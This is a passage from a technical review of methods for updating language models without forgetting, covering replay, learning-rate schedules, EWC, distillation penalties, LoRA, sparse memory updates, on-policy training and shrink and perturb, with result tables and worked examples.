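| Cosine, lowered peaks | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 | 48.8% |
| Inverse square root schedule | 0.067 | −0.007 | 0.146 | 49.4% |
| Schedule-free optimizer | 0.063 | −0.004 | 0.147 | 49.4% |
| Replay, half new | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 | 50.1% |
| Replay, half new, lowered peaks | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 | 49.3% |
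| Replay, equal shares | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 | 49.4% |
| Replay, equal shares, lowered peaks | −0.003 | 0.050 | 0.166 | 49.3% |
| LwF | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 | 49.6% |
| EWC | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 | 49.0% |
| Retrained series | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 50.6% |

The updated model, trained with half replayed data and lower peak learning rates, nearly matched the series of retrained models on earlier months and beat it on the current month. It used 2.6 times fewer training tokens than the series. The series does worse on current data partly because its latest model can be almost two years old.

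Updating saves compute by avoiding a restart from scratch every two years, so the saving depends on how often the developer needs a new model. The joint model of July 2024 was trained on 220 billion tokens, half as many as the updated models in the table. When the updated model with half replay was also trained on 220 billion, it trailed the joint model by 0.024 on earlier months and 0.042 on the current one. A developer who wanted only one model, in July 2024, would have done better to train it once on all the data.

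No learning-rate schedule prevented forgetting by itself, and extra training without replay made it worse. With monthly cosine decay, doubling the budget from 220 to 440 billion tokens improved the model on current data but widened its gap on earlier data from 0.072 to 0.082. With half replay, the same doubling narrowed the gap from 0.024 to 0.007. Model size mattered much less. At 220 billion tokens without replay, the larger model's gap was only 0.007 smaller than the one-billion-parameter model's, and with replay it was 0.004 smaller.

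LwF, which penalizes changes in the model's outputs, performed the same as ordinary training. EWC penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for old data. It reduced forgetting about as much as lowering the peak learning rates did, but the model learned the current month less well, and each run took about 30% longer.

Replaying less than half can also be reasonable. In the 220-billion-token runs, 10% replay cut the gap on earlier months from 0.072 to 0.039 and added only 0.002 to the gap on the current month. With 30% replay, the gaps were 0.028 on earlier months and 0.035 on the current month. Going from 50% to 70% reduced the gap on earlier months by only 0.002 and added 0.010 to the gap on the current month. Equal shares produced larger gaps on both earlier and current months than reserving 10% of every update for new data.

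Li and colleagues also tried replaying recent months more often than older ones. This produced gaps of 0.037 and 0.038, both worse than those from 30% replay spread evenly.

### Where replay hurts

These averages cover the whole web, parts of which change at very different speeds. Li and colleagues also tested the 440-billion-token models on answers from two question-and-answer sites and on successive versions of the manuals for two programming libraries. The table shows the gap to the joint model on the material closest in date to each update.

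| Method | Stack Overflow (programming) | PyTorch manual | Mathematics site | NumPy manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine decay, no replay | 0.045 | −0.002 | 0.030 | 0.070 |
| Replay, half new | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.008 | 0.038 |
| Replay, equal shares | 0.087 | 0.119 | −0.025 | 0.038 |
| Retrained series | 0.056 | 0.057 | −0.028 | 0.008 |

Replay hurt performance on Stack Overflow and PyTorch but improved it on mathematics and NumPy. PyTorch came out in 2016, so replaying earlier web pages uses tokens on text that cannot mention it. NumPy is much older, and without replay the models improved on its manual until 2016 and then gradually forgot it. The most useful pages for mathematics were from before February 2016.

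No single replay share therefore suits every subject. Li and colleagues suggest giving new data half of the training budget or slightly more, as a compromise that avoids poor results on any one subject. A developer who cares mostly about new programming libraries should replay less old data.

### Replay as extra training

In these experiments, replayed examples replace some of the new data. A developer with spare compute could instead keep all the new data and add old examples. Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, with models of 99 million to 6 billion parameters. They trained each model on English, then French, then German, using 100 billion tokens per language. Training took 1.33 times as much compute when replayed examples made up 25% of the training data, and twice as much when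 they made up 50%.

They also tested gradient alignment, which aims to make training on one batch help with others. The gradient $g$ of a batch is the direction in weight space in which its loss rises fastest. Training on batch $j$ with learning rate $\beta$ moves the weights by $-\beta g_j$, which changes the loss on batch $i$ by approximately

$$\Delta L_i \approx -\beta\, g_i \cdot g_j$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the step lowers both losses. If they point in opposing directions, learning one batch undoes some of the other. Abbes and colleagues encouraged agreement with an algorithm called Reptile. Every 500 batches, it keeps only a tenth of the distance the weights have moved:

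$$w \leftarrow w_{\text{old}} + 0.1\,(w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}})$$

Earlier theoretical work showed that, if the learning rate is small, this approximately favours weights at which the gradients of different batches point in similar directions. It adds almost no computation to training.

Replay and Reptile each lowered the final losses, and using both lowered them the most. The table shows the loss on English text immediately after the English stage and after the German stage.

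| Method | 560 million parameters: after English | After German | 6 billion parameters: after English | After German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 3.30 | 4.20 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| 25% replay | 2.90 | 3.53 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 50% replay | 2.55 | 3.12 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| 25% replay with Reptile | 2.70 | 3.38 | 0.95 | 1.11 |
| 50% replay with Reptile | 2.35 | 2.90 | 0.90 | 1.05 |

Much of the advantage of 25% replay appeared during the English stage, before the model had trained on a second language. In the six-billion-parameter model, English loss then rose by 0.10 both with and without replay, so reduced forgetting cannot explain the better final result. Replay in this setup also repeats examples from the current language, which gives the model extra training on it, but a drop in loss from 1.90 to 1.20 would be surprisingly large for a third more compute. The evidence for reduced forgetting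 is clearer in the one-billion-parameter model, whose English loss rose by 0.70 without replay and by 0.28 with 25% replay.

Abbes and colleagues also compared replay with using the same compute for a larger model. They concluded that 25% replay was a better use of compute than enlarging the model, but that increasing replay from 25% to 50% was a worse one. This comparison uses the same losses, so it has the same uncertainty about what replay contributed.

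### When to lower the learning rate

Replay can even help a model learn the new data, depending on the learning rate. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 training runs. Most used a 630-million-parameter model that had trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. The model then trained on another 21 billion tokens, of which between 10% and 48% were mathematical text. Each comparison kept the amount of mathematical text fixed, so runs that mixed more replay with it introduced it earlier and spread it out more.

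When the learning rate decayed throughout the 21 billion tokens, mixing the mathematics with web text gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end. When the rate stayed constant, saving it for the end was better.

When the learning rate decays, the model takes larger steps on data that comes earlier. Suppose the rate falls linearly to zero and mathematics makes up 10% of the tokens. If all the mathematics comes in the last tenth of training, the average learning rate on it is 5% of the peak. If it instead makes up a fifth of the batches in the second half, the average is 25%. With a constant rate this benefit disappears, and the model has more time to forget examples that come early.

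Replay partly compensated for a badly timed decay, but changing the schedule worked better. Losses were lowest when the learning rate was high as the mathematics data arrived and fell only near the end. In all 19 comparisons, the best decay took up between 10% and 40% of the time the model spent on new data. This supports the idea behind warmup-stable-decay, although each experiment used only one new dataset, and the best decay was the one with the lowest loss on that dataset. Replay still reduced forgetting of the web text under either kind of schedule.

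### Choosing which old examples to replay

A fixed share spends as much on material the model remembers well as on material it is losing. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, let the model's current losses decide instead. Their method scores each candidate example by how much higher its loss is than a reference:

$$\text{score}(x) = \begin{cases} L_{\text{now}}(x) - L_{\text{specialist}}(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is new} \\ L_{\text{now}}(x) - L_{\text{original}}(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is old} \end{cases}$$

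The original is the model before the update, so an old example scores highly if the model has become worse at predicting it. The specialist is a copy trained only on the new data, and it indicates how much is left to learn. At each step, the method draws twice as many candidates as it needs and trains on the half with the highest scores. At first all the old examples score zero, so new data fill the batches, and replay increases as the model forgets.

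With this method, NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model learned legal text as well as it did with 10% fixed replay, and its general loss rose by 0.071 instead of 0.125. When the model trained on German, the method settled on 24% replay and concentrated it on the subjects that the model was forgetting most.

This comparison matched the number of training tokens but not the total compute. The developer must first train the specialist to convergence, then run the model over all the extra candidates. With monthly releases, the developer might have to train a new specialist every month. Thede and colleagues point out that finding a good fixed share also takes several trial runs.

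The method can work without the original training data. Qwen3.5's developer has not released its data, so Nemotron's data was replayed instead. General loss on the legal task rose by 0.031, compared with 0.075 under fixed replay, but the benefit on benchmark tasks was smaller.

In *When to Review*, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) scheduled the replay of old examples with an algorithm designed for human flashcards, which brings back poorly remembered items sooner. On Wikipedia and code, this recovered 5 to 37 percentage points of the accuracy on old knowledge that plain sequential training had lost. For proteins, Patil and colleagues tried weighting replay by how long a sequence has persisted in the database, which requires no measurements from the model.

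### What developers disclose

The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes replay as widely used in continual pretraining and often effective. Exact data mixtures are hard to find. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) note in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that reports on recent models mention large additional rounds of training but rarely explain how the developers weighted the data. The GLM-5 report, for instance, gives a total of about 1.55 trillion tokens for this stage but no detailed recipe.

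Singhal and colleagues published the data mixture that NVIDIA used to prepare its Nemotron 3.5 models for programming tasks. It included 20% replay, 41% proposed code changes and the discussions around them, 20% whole code repositories, and 10% records of AI agents using software tools. The longest run used 500 billion tokens. About 100 billion of these were replay, drawn from a pool of roughly two trillion tokens used late in pretraining.

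After a short warm-up, they held the learning rate constant at 0.00005 for the 30-billion-parameter model, to favour the new skills, and at 0.00001 for the 120-billion-parameter model, to protect its general abilities.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe two earlier cases. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its DeepSeek-V2 model on six trillion more tokens, 30% of them replay, starting from a checkpoint saved before the learning-rate decay. Glorioso and colleagues used 60% replay in a final 50-billion-token round on high-quality data. These shares are far above the 1% to 10% that was enough for a mild change in English text, but both developers were making one large shift towards selected data rather than updating a model every month.

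## Limiting how far the model moves from what it knows

A developer who cannot replay old data can instead restrict how much the model changes during training. Some methods penalize moving the weights or outputs away from their previous values. Others train only a small part of the network.

The penalty methods share an objective, which Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026), in *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, write as the loss on new data plus a preservation term:

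$$J(w) = L_{\text{new}}(w) + c\,\Omega(w)$$

Here $w$ is all the weights, $\Omega$ grows as the model moves further from its earlier state, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty.

### Elastic weight consolidation

The simplest penalty treats all weights alike. But some weights matter much more to the old data than others, so in 2017 Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed penalizing each weight according to its importance. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), uses

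$$\Omega(w) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^{\text{old}})^2, \qquad F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \ln P(x)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2\right]$$

The importance $F_i$ is the Fisher information, an average of squared gradients on old data. It is large when a small change in weight $i$ strongly affects the probabilities the model gives to those data. Near a minimum of the old loss, $F_i$ approximates the curvature, so $\Omega$ estimates how much the old loss will rise.

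Suppose a model has two weights, $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$, with importances of 10 and 1. The loss on the new data is $\frac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 4.2)^2$, so raising either weight helps equally. With $c = 0.1$, the minimum of the EWC objective is where both derivatives are zero:

$$(w_1 + w_2 - 4.2) + 1.0\,(w_1 - 2) = 0$$
$$(w_1 + w_2 - 4.2) + 0.1\,(w_2 - 1) = 0$$

The unimportant weight therefore moves ten times as far as the important one. The table compares EWC with ordinary training and with an equal penalty on both weights, tuned to reach the same new loss as EWC.

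| Method | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | New loss | Rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.720 | 0 |
| No penalty | 2.60 | 1.60 | 0 | 1.98 |
| Equal penalty | 2.55 | 1.55 | 0.005 | 1.66 |
| EWC | 2.10 | 2.00 | 0.005 | 0.55 |

EWC raises the old loss a third as much as the equal penalty does because the model has a weight that can change with little effect on the old task. Raising $c$ to 1 would cut the rise in old loss to 0.18, but the new loss would be 0.16.

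EWC's penalty treats each weight separately, although the weights in real networks interact. Its estimate of the old loss also becomes unreliable as the weights move further from their old values. On web text, EWC reduced forgetting only about as much as lowering the learning rate did.

Distance in weight space may also be the wrong thing to limit. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small image classifier on a new task in many ways and looked for measurements that predicted how much it forgot. The change in the model's outputs on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 58% for weight change scaled by Fisher information.

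### Learning without forgetting

Learning without forgetting (LwF) keeps a frozen copy of the previous model, runs both versions on the new data, and penalizes differences between their predictions. Training one model to match another's predictions is known as distillation. A common measure of the difference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

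The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the old model gave two possible tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the updated model gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is $0.8\ln 1.6 + 0.2\ln 0.4$, or about 0.19.

LwF compares the models only on new data. If a model trained on English is learning German, matching the old model's predictions on German text does little to protect its English. This may be why LwF made no difference on the web stream. *Continual Learning for Robotics* (2019) notes that distillation generally needs stored data from each earlier task.

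A language model can generate a substitute for the stored data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, sampled text from the model before each update and penalized the KL divergence between the old and new models on that text. They tested this by taking a 205-million-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens of general web text and fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The penalty nearly eliminated forgetting, and it worked as well with generated text as with the original pretraining data.

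They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. This model had been trained to answer users, but when they gave it only the marker that opens a document, it produced text resembling its pretraining data. The KL penalty again prevented almost all forgetting, whether they applied it to this text or to the training data of OLMo 3. Ordinary replay of the OLMo data increased forgetting, perhaps because the model had to learn an unfamiliar mixture of text as well as Verilog. The KL penalty only discourages changes in the model's predictions on that text.

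The method needs a model with spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained six-million-parameter models on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with the penalty. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve in Spanish only by losing some of its English ability. Developers do train small commercial models for that long, because small models are cheaper to run.

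Penalties on outputs also preserve knowledge that the developer wants to remove. If the old model learned from records that have since been withdrawn, the penalty pushes the new model to make the same predictions, and the generated text may reproduce those records.

### Low-rank adapters

A developer can also freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) represents the change to a weight matrix $W$ as the product of two thin matrices:

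$$W = W_{\text{old}} + BA$$

If $W_{\text{old}}$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has 16.8 million entries. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, together they have 131,072 entries, or 0.8% as many. Training takes less memory because the optimizer stores its running averages only for the small matrices. A developer who keeps the adapter separate can remove it and recover the original model exactly.

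While the adapter is active, the model can still lose old abilities. The rank limits the form of the change but not its size, since the entries of $A$ and $B$ can grow. Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning, but in the mathematics experiment by Marek and colleagues, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning even though it learned less.

### Updating only selected memory slots

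In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a model whose architecture makes small updates easier. They replaced one of its ordinary layers with a memory layer, a table of a million trainable vectors called slots. For each token, each of four heads looks up only 32 slots.

Training every slot that a batch uses still causes forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore rank the slots with a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

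$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{\text{uses of slot } i \text{ in this batch}}{\text{uses of all slots in this batch}} \times \ln\frac{N + 1}{N_i + 1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of background batches of general text, set to 1,000, and $N_i$ is the number that use slot $i$. Suppose a batch makes 10,000 lookups. A slot with 40 of those lookups that appears in 999 background batches scores 0.000004. A slot with only 10 lookups that appears in 9 background batches scores 0.0046, more than 1,000 times as much. Training updates only the highest-scoring slots and freezes the rest of the model.

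In the main test, a 1.3-billion-parameter model learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, with 500 trainable slots per step. Its score on a different set of general questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for full fine-tuning. Neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning learned more of the new facts.

Lin and colleagues chose the best optimizer for each method, and the simpler one they used for the memory model further reduced its forgetting. The memory model still forgot less than the others when all the methods used AdamW, the usual choice for language models.

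Most existing models have no memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to add them to a pretrained model and reports rapid learning with little forgetting.

### Training on the model's own outputs

In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate answers that people or other models wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Training is called on-policy if it uses outputs from the current version of the model. Several groups have found that on-policy training causes much less forgetting, even without an explicit penalty.

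Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a seven-billion-parameter robot model on picking up objects. They trained dozens of models with different settings, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between new and earlier tasks. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while hardly changing performance on earlier tasks, whereas supervised fine-tuning made that performance substantially worse as the new skill improved.

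They explain this by how far the outputs have to move. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and two correct answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers and can raise their probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, which keeps their original ratio. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is $\ln 2.5$, or 0.92. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that always give the less likely correct answer raises that answer's probability to 1, which gives a divergence of $\ln 10$, or 2.3. Both methods make the model always correct, but supervised fine-tuning changes its outputs more.

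In the language model experiments, the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. To test whether a smaller divergence reduces forgetting, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal calculated which correct labels would change their small image classifier's outputs least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage appears to come from the answers the model learns, and other training methods can also reduce forgetting this way.

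*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found a large difference. The table shows the gain on the training task and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement. IFEval tests instruction following, and Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle.

| Model and task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
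|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Reinforcement learning often includes a KL penalty, but removing it made little difference except when Llama trained on IFEval. Chen and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the model had generated before training, but the model still forgot a great deal. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of the forgetting and took less computation than generating them at every step.

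Generated text worked in the experiments by Marek and colleagues, while the original model's answers failed in those by Chen and colleagues. The difference may come from how the two groups used the text. Chen and colleagues trained only on answers to the new task, whereas Marek and colleagues generated general text and used it to keep the old predictions from changing.

Chen and colleagues also report that the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments, so it may be a useful guide within one set-up but not a general rule.

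### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, which many datasets lack. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, replace the score with a second copy of the model that sees a worked example. Each training step works as follows:

1. Give the student, the model in training, a question, and let it generate an answer.
2. Give the teacher the same question together with an expert's answer.
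3. Compare the probabilities that the two assign to each token of the student's answer.
4. Update the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The teacher's weights are an exponential moving average of the student's. Because the two share most of their knowledge, the teacher's answers stay fairly close to the student's own. On a tool-use task, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42% of problems alone and all of them when it saw the expert's answer. The teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning.

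They also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its pretraining, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles. Indirect questions required the model to use a fact that the question did not mention.

| Method | Direct questions fully correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Continual pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
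| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, correct article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

When the model learned three skills in sequence, self-distillation kept the earlier ones while supervised fine-tuning lost them. But the method depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On science questions, self-distillation was worse than supervised fine-tuning for a three-billion-parameter model, four points better at seven billion and seven points better at 14 billion. It also had trouble teaching step-by-step reasoning to a model that did not already do it. Some student models picked up phrases such as "Based on the text..." from the teacher, even though they had not been given a text.

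The benefit may not be general, because experiments with a related method, SDPO, gave conflicting results. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that SDPO learned new tasks with less forgetting than GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that over a sequence of tasks, SDPO forgot more than GRPO and sometimes collapsed, because the teacher and student reinforced each other's errors.

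*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) reports experiments that varied the source of the answers and the learning rate separately while a weaker model learned from a stronger one. The learning rate determined how much the model forgot, and the source of the answers did not necessarily matter much. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, however, a lower learning rate could not fully replace on-policy training. It reduced forgetting in supervised fine-tuning, but the model failed to reach the same score on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

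### Costs and stages of training

The table lists what each method adds to ordinary training, and where the results above come from.

| Method | Extra memory | Extra computation | Stage of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Old weights and one importance value per weight | About 30% longer runs on web text | Continual pretraining |
| LwF | A copy of the old model | Running the copy on every batch | Continual pretraining |
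| KL penalty on generated text | A copy of the old model and the text | Generating the text and training on a second batch at each step | Fine-tuning |
| LoRA | None; it saves memory | Little or none | Fine-tuning |
| Sparse memory updates | A memory layer and its usage counts | Counting and ranking slots | Fine-tuning |
| Reinforcement learning with GRPO | Generated answers | Generating several answers per question | Fine-tuning |
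| Self-distillation | A teacher model | About 2.5 times the computation and four times the training time of supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning |

The most impressive results come from fine-tuning, and it is unclear how many of them would carry over to continual pretraining. Reinforcement learning works when the model sometimes produces a good answer and the developer can recognize it. A new web page or protein sequence doesn't come with a way to check answers, and the model may have almost no chance of generating it. Self-distillation can introduce new facts, but Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues first had to turn the articles in their disaster experiment into questions and answers.

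### Weight decay and pulls towards the initial weights

Penalties that keep weights near their previous values are easy to confuse with two others that aim to preserve plasticity. Ordinary weight decay pulls weights towards zero, and a method Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023 pulls them towards the random values they had before any training.

Suppose a weight started at 0.1, was 2.0 after the last release and is now 2.5. A penalty of $\frac{c}{2}(w - w_{\text{target}})^2$ pulls the weight toward $w_{\text{target}}$ with a force of $c\,(w - w_{\text{target}})$.

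| Target | Force on the weight | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Previous value, 2.0 | $0.5c$ | Retaining old knowledge |
| Zero | $2.5c$ | Limiting weight growth |
| Initial value, 0.1 | $2.4c$ | Keeping the network able to learn |

The second and third penalties also pull the weights away from what the model learned from earlier releases. Papers on fine-tuning sometimes call the pretrained weights "initial", but a pull towards those weights retains old knowledge.

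In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues pretrained models with different weight decay values, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Weight decay multiplies each weight by $1 - \eta\delta$ at every step, in addition to the gradient update, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ is the weight decay value. Developers usually set $\delta$ to 0.1. The table shows which of the values they tested gave the lowest pretraining loss and which gave the best average performance after fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks.

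| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

For the OLMo model trained longer, raising the value from 0.1 to 0.3 increased pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.621, or about 1% in perplexity. Raising it to 1.0 increased perplexity by about 10%. Both models still did noticeably better after fine-tuning than the model with the usual 0.1.

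Stronger decay also made the models' internal representations easier to separate into categories and reduced overfitting to the pretraining data. These effects might explain the improvement, but the experiments do not show that they caused it. The best decay value was lower after longer training, so the benefit may shrink for commercial models, which are often trained on far more than 140 tokens per parameter.

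Each of these models adapted to only one new dataset. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues kept weight decay at 0.1 in their much longer multilingual experiments, so it is unknown whether a higher value would have delayed the decline they measured. A developer with a finished model also cannot change its pretraining, so they would have to test stronger decay during later updates.

### Addressing both problems at once

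Cho and colleagues combined a partial reset with weight averaging, for developers who have plenty of old data to replay. They call the method weight space consolidation. For each new task, it works as follows:

1. Save the weights from the end of the previous task.
2. Train for a short time on a mixture of new and old data.
3. Score each weight by the size and consistency of its recent gradients.
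4. Keep the top 20% unchanged and move the others halfway back to their saved values.
5. Continue training while keeping a running average of the weights.
6. Use the average as the final model and as the start of the next task.

If a low-scoring weight was 1.0 before the task and is 1.6 after the short first round, step 4 moves it to 1.3. Cho and colleagues intend this reset to restore plasticity, although it moves the weight back towards its old value. They argue that weights with weak gradients contribute little to the new task, and that resetting them gives the remaining training a better starting point.

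The image experiments suggest that averaging improves accuracy more than the reset does. With 200 stored examples for each class of CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the full method reached 73.6% accuracy. It reached 72.3% without the reset and 70.8% without the averaging. Plain replay reached 71.6% in a separate comparison, so the reset helped only in combination with averaging. Resetting at every training step instead of once per task cut accuracy to 63.1%.

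They also trained an instruction-following Llama 3.2 model with more than a billion parameters on eight tasks from different domains. When they stored more than 20% of the old data, their method beat plain replay and several ways of merging separately trained models. It scored 2% to 9% higher than merging methods that keep a separate model for every task, and it needed memory for two models instead of eight. Eight tasks may be too few for plasticity loss to appear, as Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the method learns and retains a short sequence of tasks than that it keeps a language model plastic over years of updates.

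## Shrink and perturb: scaling down the weights and adding noise

Shrink and perturb changes the weights once per release, just before training begins, whereas penalties and weight decay act at every training step. Ash and Adams proposed the method in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) to close a gap they had found between warm-started networks and networks trained from scratch.

### The cost of a warm start

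Ash and Adams randomly split a set of training images in half. They trained one network on the first half until it stopped improving and then on all the images (a warm start). They trained another on all the images from random weights. Both fitted the training data equally well, but on unseen CIFAR-10 images, an 18-layer ResNet (a standard image classifier) trained with the Adam optimizer reached 74.4% accuracy after the warm start and 78.0% from random weights.

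| Network and dataset | After the first half | Warm start, all images | Random weights, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 70.5% | 74.4% | 78.0% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 31.5% | 35.0% | 41.4% |
| ResNet, SVHN (house numbers) | 92.3% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| Three-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 36.1% | 39.4% |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 31.8% | 33.3% | 33.8% |

Adding the second half of the CIFAR-100 images raised the warm-started ResNet's accuracy by 3.5 points, about a third of the gain for a fresh network. Both halves came from the same distribution, so a shift in the data cannot explain the gap. Warm-starting barely hurt logistic regression, probably because its loss has no separate local minima where training could get stuck.

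A few passes through the first half of the data were enough to lower the network's final accuracy. Ash and Adams tried many combinations of batch size and learning rate, and some warm-started networks matched fresh ones. But these took as long to train as fresh networks, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights, so training had in effect erased the warm start. Strong L2 regularization improved both kinds of network but left a gap of about nine points between them, although the results varied a lot between runs.

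### The update rule

Shrink and perturb sets each weight to

$$w_{\text{new}} = \lambda\, w_{\text{old}} + p, \qquad p \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

where the shrink factor $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and $p$ is random noise. With $\lambda = 1$ and no noise, this is an ordinary warm start. With $\lambda = 0$, only the noise remains.

Because the size of the initial random weights usually differs between layers, Ash and Adams took the noise from a freshly initialized network and scaled it down. Suppose an old weight is 1.5 and the fresh network has 0.2 in the same position. With a shrink factor of 0.6 and a noise scale of 0.01, the new weight is $0.6 \times 1.5 + 0.01 \times 0.2 = 0.902$.

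### Why a simple network keeps its predictions

For one kind of network, shrinking provably leaves every predicted class unchanged. The network must have no biases (constants added in each layer) and must use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For any positive $\lambda$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda z) = \lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so the factor passes straight through each layer. With three layers,

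$$\lambda W_3\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\lambda W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda W_1 x)\big) = \lambda^3\, W_3\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x)\big)$$

The outputs of the last layer, called logits, all shrink by the same factor, so the largest stays the largest. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the logits for three classes are 4, 2 and 0. A shrink factor of 0.6 multiplies them by $0.6^3 = 0.216$.

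| Class | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.867 | 0.864 | 0.483 |
| B | 2 | 0.117 | 0.432 | 0.314 |
| C | 0 | 0.016 | 0 | 0.204 |

The network still picks class A, with much less confidence.

### Where the proof fails

Biases are the first difficulty. Scaling every parameter of a three-layer network by 0.6 multiplies the last layer's bias by 0.6 but the signal from the input by 0.216, so the bias counts almost three times as much relative to that signal as before. The effect can be mild, as a ReLU network with biases lost accuracy only when Ash and Adams set $\lambda$ below 0.6.

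Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, depart further from the proof's assumptions. Each block adds its output to its input through a residual connection, so signals pass through different numbers of weight matrices depending on their path. For example, suppose a block computes $h + F(h)$, where $F$ contains two weight matrices with a ReLU between them and $h$ comes from an embedding table. Shrinking the weights and the embedding table changes the result to $\lambda h + \lambda^3 F(h)$. If $h$ contributes (1, 0) to the scores of two tokens and $F(h)$ contributes (0, 2), the original scores are (1, 2) and the second token scores higher. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the scores become (0.6, 0.432) and the first token scores higher.

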